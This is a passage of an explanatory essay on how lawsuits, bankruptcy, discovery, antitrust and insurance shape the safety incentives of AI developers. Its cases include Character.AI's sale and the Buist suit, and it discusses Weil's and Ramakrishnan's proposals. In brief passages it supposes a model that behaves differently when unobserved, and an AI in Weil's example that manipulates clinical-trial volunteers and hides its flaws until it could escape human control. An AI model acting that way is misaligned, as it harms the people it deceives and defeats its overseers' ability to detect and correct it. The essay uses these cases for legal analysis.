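Meta guaranteed the states $12 billion. Most of the remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and payments. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. These conditions address the risk that making one company safer will send its users to a competitor. A settlement with an AI developer could likewise require modest precautions at first and stricter ones once its competitors are bound too.

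It is hard to say how much private suits contributed. The attorneys general filed their own case in 2023, and the settlement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts in place. But private plaintiffs had shown five months earlier that a jury would blame a platform's design for a user's depression. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credits pending legislation in California and the evidence emerging at the states' trial.

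Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026) reported in June that early verdicts were influencing corporate behavior. It noted that Meta and Snap had both announced new protections for teenagers that month, after the March verdict and a settlement with a school district in May. Roblox, a gaming platform, had agreed in April to verify all users' ages, though in a deal with Nevada's attorney general. The law professor Adam Zimmerman told Bloomberg Law that such litigation can resemble "a junior varsity Congress". The timing makes it plausible that the verdicts influenced Meta and Snap, but both companies also faced more trials and a children's safety bill that was advancing in the Senate.

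### Why the Uber verdicts taught less

Bloomberg Law also cites Uber, which launched a feature in March 2026 that lets women request women drivers. The launch came a month after Uber lost a federal trial over an alleged rape by a driver, but Uber had begun testing the feature in American cities in July 2025, so the verdict can't have been the original cause. The thousands of lawsuits accusing Uber of failing to offer this kind of protection are a more plausible influence, since many came before the test.

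Uber's trials produced very different results. In 2025 a California jury found that the company had been negligent but that its negligence was not a substantial cause of the alleged assault. The Arizona jury in February awarded $8.5 million, and a North Carolina jury in April awarded $5,000 for unwanted touching. Bloomberg Tax's *Uber Lawyers Unfazed After Passenger Sexual Assault Verdicts* compares the three verdicts. Uber had picked the North Carolina case, and the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom saw the company's loss there as a sign of serious risk for it, according to The New York Times' *Second Jury Finds Uber Responsible for Sexual Assault by a Driver* (2026).

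The larger award does little to show which safety measures Uber should have taken. Jurors in Arizona saw that Uber's software had scored the trip's risk at 0.81 out of 1 before sending the driver without a warning (JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026)). They still rejected the claims of negligence and defective design, and held Uber liable because the driver appeared to be acting on its behalf (Daily Journal's *Uber liable in first sexual-assault MDL bellwether; jury awards $8.5M* (2026)). On that theory Uber has a reason to prevent assaults, because it has to pay for them however careful it has been.

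By July, Judge Charles Breyer was asking for new test cases because the verdicts had not clarified whether Uber was negligent, according to Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL*. Uber then settled the third federal case just before opening statements, as Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reports. Chatbot cases could go the same way. A jury might blame OpenAI for one death because of a missing warning and clear it of another because of the user's medical history. OpenAI could settle the cases it was likely to lose, and no verdict would establish what a chatbot has to do to be safe.

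### What happened when Character.AI failed

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). Two years earlier, Google had paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired its founders, and Character.AI used much of the money to buy out its investors. This happened about two months before Garcia sued, so most of the money was gone before the first family could claim any. The lawsuits may have hastened the company's failure, but it had also lost the people who built its models.

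On December 2, Character.AI announced it had chosen a buyer for its platform, brand and AI models. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A venture fund owns the buyer and formed it in November, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. A judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

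Character.AI's bankruptcy automatically stops private suits against the company, so people with claims must seek payment through the bankruptcy instead. Secured lenders and the lawyers handling the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured users generally share what is left with other unsecured creditors. The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash. If that were all the company had and it owed $100 million, creditors would receive less than 45 cents on the dollar.

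Those creditors probably can't pursue the new owner for the rest. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would be liable for injuries it causes, but normally not for earlier ones. Conway's decision to keep Google in Garcia's case is therefore especially valuable to other families, because Google can pay even if a smaller developer can't.

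A class action would not have avoided this shortage of money. It might have imposed duties on the company before it failed, but a buyer can escape many of a seller's promises. Character.AI's limit on minors was largely its own policy. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on any sale, and the draft contract for the main assets included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The buyer's promises about users' privacy end when the sale closes, according to a later article by Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

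The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will maintain its safety standards and that the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale does include the models, which Jones argues may still contain what they learned from children's chats. He wants the judge to pause the sale until someone examines how Character.AI trained the models. The attorneys general have asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, citing FTC orders that made other companies destroy algorithms built from improperly collected information.

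States have an advantage over the families because bankruptcy does not automatically stop a state from enforcing its safety and consumer protection laws, though it limits the state's ability to collect money. The new owner will also have to obey SB 243, even if the contract leaves out its requirements. For protections that no statute requires, users will depend on what the judge writes into the sale order.

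## What lawsuits bring to light and what fear of them suppresses

Plaintiffs in an ordinary lawsuit can demand the kind of examination that Jones wants for Character.AI's models. Discovery gives their lawyers access to internal messages and engineers' testimony that reporters and outside researchers cannot get. The evidence they find may matter more than the damages they win. But companies know their files may end up in court, which gives them a reason to avoid writing things down or running tests that might turn out badly.

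### Who gets to see the evidence

Federal rules let each side demand anything relevant to a claim or defense, if the burden is proportionate to what is at stake. An AI developer may have to hand over training data, source code, test results and chat messages. Each side can normally question up to ten witnesses, for up to seven hours apiece. Lawyers' confidential advice is off limits, and so is most of the work they commission to prepare for a lawsuit.

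Most of this material never reaches the public. Judges routinely sign protective orders, which let a company mark documents as confidential and limit who may read them. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge could stop a newspaper from publishing what it learned in discovery as a defendant. Documents become public mainly when lawyers attach them to a motion or show them to a jury. Federal courts in California generally require "compelling reasons" to seal a document attached to a motion about the merits, so the public learns most from cases that reach such a motion.

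A settlement usually ends the disclosures. Anthropic settled with the authors before a trial planned for December 2025, and Bloomberg Government reported that the role of the pirated books in training was still unclear. At a trial, the authors' lawyers could have questioned Anthropic's engineers about that in front of a jury.

Tobacco litigation shows how much discovery can reveal to the public when plaintiffs insist on publication. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the cigarette makers in 1994 and obtained about 35 million pages of documents. The companies withheld many files as confidential legal advice, but the judge ordered them to hand over some 39,000 after finding evidence that they had used lawyers to hide fraud. When the case settled in 1998, after a 15-week trial, the companies agreed to keep the documents open to the public. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on such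 documents when she ruled that the industry had deceived smokers for decades. But a state won that access, and class lawyers who earn a percentage of a settlement fund have less reason to accept a smaller fund in exchange for publication.

### What AI cases have disclosed

AI lawsuits have mostly revealed how developers got their data. Besides Anthropic's messages, the public has seen filings unsealed in January 2025 from the authors' suit against Meta. In them, an engineer expresses unease about downloading pirated books on a company laptop. According to a memo in the same filings, the decision to use LibGen had gone up to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg.

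Disclosures like these help later plaintiffs. Lawyers for the music company BMG wrote in their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that other suits had "already shed light on" copyright infringement by Anthropic. BMG has an interest in describing the earlier cases that way, but its complaint shows why a company might fear discovery more than the damages in any one case.

Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins revealed more about how a developer is run. In testimony that became public in late 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, described a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He had written it for the board members who later fired Altman. Subscribers suing over usage limits could not have demanded that memo, because it would have been irrelevant to their claims. For the same reason, copyright suits produce messages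 about books but little about how models behave in safety tests.

### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other news organizations suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The best evidence is what ChatGPT has told its users, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all the output it would otherwise have erased, including chats users had deleted but excluding those of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. The duty to save new chats ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

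The two sides then fought over how many conversations the plaintiffs' lawyers could read. The news organizations asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and later proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. It said more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Chats that contain no copied material can still matter, because they help show whether ChatGPT's overall use is fair.

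The users whose chats are in the sample are not parties to the case, and Wang refused to let a user who objected join it. Removing names may not hide the identity of someone who describes a rare illness, an employer and a small town. The protective order keeps the chats confidential, which reduces the harm to users but also limits what the public can learn. Researchers, for example, cannot use the 20 million conversations to estimate how often a chatbot encourages delusions.

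The order also gave developers a reason to store fewer logs, since a court can't make a company produce logs it never kept. Storing fewer would protect users' privacy, but a developer needs logs to notice that someone is planning an attack or that an AI agent has misbehaved.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The same incentive applies to safety research. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of liability will discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing "novel and poorly understood risks". Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for suing developers, but calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks.

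A safety test creates a record of what the developer knew. A developer that knew of a danger and released the model anyway is more likely to lose in court and to owe punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Without the test there is no such record, so the developer may be better off not testing.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that would cost users $1 billion. A $5 million test would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $100 million. If the developer doesn't test, it expects to pay 6% of any harm, as in the earlier chatbot example:

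20% × 6% × $1 billion = $12 million

If the developer tests and finds the flaw, the record makes it much more dangerous to leave the flaw in. Say it would then expect to pay 30% of the harm, or $300 million. It would rather pay for the fix, so its expected cost is:

$5 million + 20% × $100 million = $25 million

The developer saves $13 million by not testing, although the test and the fix would have prevented $200 million in expected harm. Not testing is cheaper only because the developer expects to pay for so little of the harm from a flaw it never looked for. If it expected to pay for more than 12.5% of that harm, testing would be cheaper.

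Courts can raise that cost. Manufacturers have a duty to test their products, and in the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held them to the knowledge of an expert in their field. A developer also can't excuse skipping a test by pointing out that its competitors skipped it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

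It's harder to apply that duty to a danger nobody understands yet. The plaintiff would have to show which test a careful developer would have run and what it would have found, and the best evidence would come from the test the developer skipped. The developer may also have no way to fix what a test finds. If a test suggests that a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched, the developer may have to choose between withholding the model and releasing it with a damaging document on file.

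Courts can award punitive damages for some deliberate ignorance. California allows them for "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, so a developer that cancels a test because its engineers expect a bad result risks punitive damages if an email showing that reason survives. But willful blindness normally requires that the company already suspected the danger, so the rule doesn't reach a company that never hired anyone to investigate.

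Jurors may also punish a company for studying a risk. In an experiment published in 2000, Viscusi described car accidents to almost 500 mock jurors. They were harsher on companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save than on companies that had not. This supports the claim that documented knowledge raises damages, but the jurors may have objected mainly to putting a price on life, and they might be less harsh on a company that had only tested its product.

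### Whether companies look less

Tobacco companies suppressed research partly because they feared lawsuits. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested it was addictive. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984. Ten years later he told Congress that executives had been worried about litigation.

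The closest evidence about a frontier developer comes from Meta's social media business. In a 2020 study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta ended the project, and one employee compared keeping quiet about the results to what the tobacco companies had done. Meta says the study's method was flawed. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta disputed this and said it had not deleted any findings. If the judge was right, Meta did what Ramakrishnan predicts, though with social media research rather than tests of AI models.

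Fear of lawsuits does not always suppress disclosure. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implied about 1.2 million people, a figure plaintiffs could use against the company. However, the lawsuits had already drawn attention to the problem, so OpenAI had less to lose by publishing than a developer that discovers a danger nobody suspects.

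Hopkins's study of accounting compared companies before and after suing them became harder, but there doesn't seem to be a similar study of AI developers. Such a study would be difficult because there is little record of tests that nobody ran. Developers do have an incentive not to investigate, but nobody knows how much safety research it has prevented.

### Protecting disclosure or requiring it

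Lawmakers could weaken the incentive by keeping some safety reports out of court. Since 2005 a federal law has shielded reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations from most lawsuits. Plaintiffs in damages suits can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a plane crash as evidence. A similar rule could let a developer send alarming test results to a government institute without giving plaintiffs a copy of the report. The rule would have to leave the underlying facts open to discovery, or companies could hide evidence by reporting it. Even then, injured people would find it harder to prove what a developer knew.

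Lawmakers could also require developers to investigate and keep records. Kierans and colleagues want comprehensive safety documentation and argue that openness reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that nuclear operators with thorough governance records can face less liability and get insurance more easily.

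This only seems to contradict Ramakrishnan, because a record can help a developer that found a danger and dealt with it, and hurt one that released the model anyway. A developer deciding whether to test doesn't yet know which position it will be in. A legal requirement to test would take away that choice.

Paperwork alone would not be enough. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge continued despite formal compliance. Someone outside the company has to check whether its tests could have found a problem, which is why Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to do so.

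### When slowing down is the alleged violation

Plaintiffs can also sue developers for being too cautious together, as four subscribers did in *Buist v. Anthropic*, an antitrust class action filed on September 18, 2026. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

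The case starts with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on September 12 that called for "industry-wide coordination" to slow AI progress. According to Levine, the plaintiffs allege that Musk endorsed it within about an hour, that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. They also allege that a working group of company representatives had been meeting since July. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

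Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. In a typical case, competitors agree to raise prices. Here the price stays the same, but the plaintiffs say subscribers get a worse product than competition would have given them, and they call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". For example, if a $20 monthly subscription would have been worth $21 without the agreement, 20 million subscribers would lose $120 million in six months, which antitrust law would triple to $360 million. The plaintiffs also want an injunction.

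The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. But in July, senior employees at several of the companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has also said it would expect to slow down or pause if competitors verifiably did the same. If the companies are right about that pressure, the plaintiffs leave open the option that competition makes hardest to take.

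The companies will probably argue first that they never made an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, strengthened the plaintiffs' case when he confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But the companies could have been working on safety without agreeing to slow down.

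If there was an agreement, the outcome may depend on which legal standard the court applies. Courts treat price fixing as illegal *per se* and don't consider justifications for it. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A March 2026 Lawfare article described a coordinated pause as a hard case.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) nevertheless tentatively argues for applying the rule of reason to a pact among AI engineers not to build systems unsafely, in part because it would not directly affect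 price or output. An agreement between companies to improve their products more slowly is harder to defend on that ground.

The weakest part of the lawsuit is its claim of injury. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected the products they pay for, because models take months to develop. They would also have to estimate how good Claude or Gemini would have been without the agreement. OpenAI and SpaceX can point to the class waivers in their terms. As of October 3, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is scheduled for December 23.

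The suit may discourage cooperation before a judge rules on it. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan explains that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's as evidence of intent. A company therefore creates evidence against itself when it openly asks whether a safety measure is legal, just as it does when it tests a model. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand the working group's notes, so the companies' lawyers may already be advising their clients to take fewer notes.

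Some researchers think antitrust law was discouraging safety work before this suit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that companies may avoid joint testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models, perhaps because of antitrust concerns. That explanation is plausible, but companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from competitors. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

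An agreement among dominant companies to slow down together deserves suspicion, because it frees each of them from worrying about losing its position to the others. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission also doubted the companies' sincerity, and Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. A private suit could expose a cartel that uses safety as an excuse.

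But the rules for class actions favor this kind of suit over most suits about unsafe AI. Subscribers are a natural class and can seek triple damages, while people whom an untested model has put at risk but not harmed usually can't collect damages in federal court. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that agreeing with competitors to delay a model is legally riskier than releasing it.

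## Why damages after the fact fit catastrophic risk poorly

People a developer has put at risk usually cannot sue for damages until something goes wrong. This rule is reasonable for a misleading subscription, because the company can refund everyone later. It works much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or kill the people who might have sued.

### Four conditions for relying on lawsuits

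In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should make companies pay for harm and when it should set safety rules in advance. He identified four conditions that matter:

- Who knows more about the risk. Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage if it understands the danger better than a regulator does.
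- Whether the company can pay for all the harm. If it can't, it has too little reason to prevent it.
- Whether anyone will sue. Victims may not if the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.
- How much each system costs to run. Courts act only after an accident, whereas regulators also have to supervise companies that would never have caused one.

Shavell found that knowledge and running costs generally favor liability, while the other two conditions favor regulation. He concluded that a sensible system would usually combine liability and regulation.

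Frontier AI developers are likely to know much more about their models than regulators do, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. This is still a reason to favor liability over regulation. But developers don't fully understand their own models either, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage them from finding out more. Regulators could also close some of the knowledge gap. Dario Amodei has called for mandatory testing by the government or licensed organizations, and for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

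The usual argument that regulation costs more to run than litigation is weak here because there are so few frontier developers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government can keep track of these companies without a large expansion. Litigation isn't cheap either. The judge in the Anthropic copyright case awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, enough to pay 400 inspectors about $250,000 each for a year.

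The choice between liability and regulation therefore depends mostly on whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe and whether anyone could successfully sue.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is:

1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The developer is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that. Even if it were certain to lose in court, its own expected loss would be only:

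1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Now suppose a $20 billion precaution would eliminate the risk. Society would be $80 billion better off, but a developer that cares only about its own money will reject the precaution because it would spend $20 billion to save $10 billion. In this sense, even a trillion-dollar company is judgment-proof. Multiplying damages could restore the incentive when a company often escapes paying for ordinary harm, but it doesn't help if the company couldn't pay the original sum.

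The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to limit the harm any further. In his example, a precaution that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would have an expected value of $80 billion to society but none to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way.

The trillion-dollar developer has a close real counterpart in Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). But a valuation isn't money that victims can collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's prospectus that it had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its November share sale, the largest ever,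 raised $81 billion. After a catastrophe, the share price would probably collapse, and the company's computing suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever was left.

Deterrence depends more on what the owners lose than on what the victims receive, and the owners could lose the whole $1 trillion either way. But liability may then add very little, because if the scandal alone would destroy the company, the threat of damages gives its owners no further reason to be careful. The possibility of a government bailout would reduce what they have at stake. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists bailouts among the distortions that can weaken a company's incentive to be careful, and asks whether the frontier AI industry is already too big to fail.

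Real developers may care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay is some evidence against Mowshowitz's conclusion, drawn from the prospectus a month earlier, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But a safety policy that depends on an executive's values would exist without lawsuits, and it could end when the executive leaves or a competitor gets ahead. The prospectus warns investors that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could hurt Anthropic's competitive position, according to EconoTimes'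 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so a developer's expected liability for extinction is zero no matter how likely it is. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Courts might also stop functioning after a disaster that many people survived.

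### Proving who caused it

Even a developer that could pay damages may never have to. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. In a large attack, criminals might use one company's model to find a flaw in a power grid's software and another's to write the code that exploits it. Someone else might have removed the second model's safeguards after its developer published the weights. Each developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its model.

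Courts have occasionally dealt with this kind of uncertainty. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's supreme court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Dividing damages this way was fair partly because the pills were essentially identical. AI models differ, so the same rule would make a careful developer with many users pay more than a reckless one with few.

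Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil suggests that Meta's release of Llama 3.1 may have helped competitors catch up with the leading developers and so pushed the whole industry to hurry. If another company's rushed model later hurt someone, the victim couldn't sue Meta for intensifying the race.

A developer can also argue that it isn't responsible for harm that occurred because a criminal chose to misuse its model. This defense usually fails if the misuse was foreseeable, and developers have made foreseeability easier to prove. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, warns of malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, because they thought liability would be bad for society or too hard for courts to manage. Judges have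 also limited damages simply because "enormous" liability seemed unfair. A developer might therefore be less likely to pay in full for a catastrophe than for a moderate accident.

Precedent would normally resolve such questions, but few courts have ruled on liability for general-purpose models. Each state has its own tort law, and most claims settle before a judge rules. A case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, but developers, Ball notes, make small changes to their models almost every week. By the time an appeals court decided how much testing a 2026 model needed, its ruling might be of little use for judging the models then on sale.

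Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that slow litigation can also encourage caution, because companies want to avoid years of expense and bad publicity. This may make a developer more careful in general, but it doesn't show which precautions to take. Courts learned how to judge car makers from thousands of crashes, none of which threatened civilization. If the first case about a catastrophic AI failure is also the last, courts won't be able to apply what they learn from it.

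### Strict liability and a stronger negligence rule

According to Weil, negligence suits have a more basic limitation. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have taken the trip. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. A developer that followed common practice could escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

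Weil would solve this with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A developer would then have to account for the risk that remains after every known precaution, and might decide to wait. Strict liability could also make developers less afraid to create records, because a plaintiff claiming compensation wouldn't need to show what the company knew.

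Courts may not impose strict liability on AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually don't apply strict liability to manufacturers after they have sold a dangerous object. A legislature could impose it, but bankruptcy would still limit how much a developer pays. The $10 billion in the example already assumes the developer would lose every case, so strict liability can raise its expected loss to that amount but no higher.

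Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it better accounts for benefits that a developer doesn't capture. For example, a model might bring society $50 billion in benefits, of which the developer would keep $10 billion, and cause $20 billion in expected harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 billion by releasing the model, so it would withhold something worth a net $30 billion to society. Under negligence, a careful developer could release it. Weil answers that customers who benefit will pay higher prices. That works for benefits that customers receive, but not for a discovery that everyone else can copy for free.

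Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to make negligence law more effective against AI developers:

- Courts generally don't let people sue for carelessness that costs them only money or causes only distress. Ramakrishnan would allow it when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, for instance by defrauding people.
- A plaintiff normally has to show exactly what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan would borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability law. If a model did something close to a crime or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could expect, the case could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

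The malfunction doctrine looks especially useful when a developer has skipped the relevant safety test, because plaintiffs could rely on what the model did. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change to liability would be enough, and calls regulation that acts before harm occurs "urgently required". The proposals would make it easier to win a case against a solvent developer, but they wouldn't address harm too large for any developer to pay for.

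### Charging for near misses

Weil's answer to the bankruptcy problem is to collect the money before the catastrophe. Some small accidents reveal a much larger danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A more capable system with similar flaws might hide them until it could escape human control. When the injured volunteers sue, Weil would have the developer also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

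In the earlier example, the developer ignores $90 billion of the $100 billion expected loss. Suppose 50 smaller accidents from the same flaw would be likely to happen first. A court could recover the missing sum by adding:

$90 billion ÷ 50 = $1.8 billion

to the damages in each case. A trillion-dollar company can pay $1.8 billion. If the $20 billion precaution would also prevent the small accidents, the developer now saves $100 billion by taking it.

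This depends on having enough small accidents as warnings. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address a harm 1,000 times as large as a company and its insurers can cover. Weil concedes that with only ten, punitive damages probably can't deter the most extreme risks. The table applies this reasoning to the same 1% risk.

| Small accidents per catastrophe | Expected accidents at a 1% risk | Punitive damages needed for each |
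|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | $9 billion |
| 10 | 0.1 | $900 billion |

In the last row, damages in a single lawsuit over a modest injury would have to equal nine-tenths of the company's value, which no court is likely to order.

A subtler problem is that developers could prevent the small accidents that warn of a larger danger without removing the danger itself. It may be much cheaper to train a model not to lie to trial volunteers than to find out why it lied. The developer would then avoid punitive damages without anyone else getting the warning. It could also pay victims quickly and secretly before they sued. Weil's idea works best when the same fix prevents both the small accidents and the large one, but a court would struggle to tell when that is true.

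Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The damages per accident in the first row assume a 1% chance, and would fall to $180 million at 0.1% or rise to $18 billion at 10%. Experts' estimates of the danger of AI vary even more widely than that. Weil acknowledges that researchers still need to develop methods for estimating these risks.

The Constitution may be an even greater obstacle. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate due process, and struck down a $2 million award to a customer who had lost $4,000 because his new car had been repainted. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the injured volunteers in a clinical trial received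 $10 million in compensation, the limit on punitive damages would normally be about $90 million, one-twentieth of what Weil's method requires. Fifty such cases would cost the developer $5 billion, including the compensation. With the $10 billion it already expects to lose, the total would be $15 billion, too little to make it spend $20 billion.

*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) seems to support punitive damages for a near miss. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people who aren't part of the case, and explained that the potential harm in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill would not be part of a suit over a clinical trial.

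Punitive damages also normally require malice or reckless disregard for others, whereas Weil's calculation depends on the size of the risk. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by making developers pay the state a fixed penalty for each dangerous incident. That would keep Weil's economic logic but be closer to regulation than to a private lawsuit.

### Making developers buy insurance

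Insurance can make a judgment-proof company more careful, though it can have the opposite effect on other companies. If the developer in the example had to carry insurance for the harm it couldn't afford to pay for, its insurer would have a reason to charge it for the risk or insist that it take the precaution.

Fire insurance is a simpler example. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbors, but the owner doesn't benefit from the neighbors' protection and so spends too little on fire resistance. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from preventing a fire in any of the houses.

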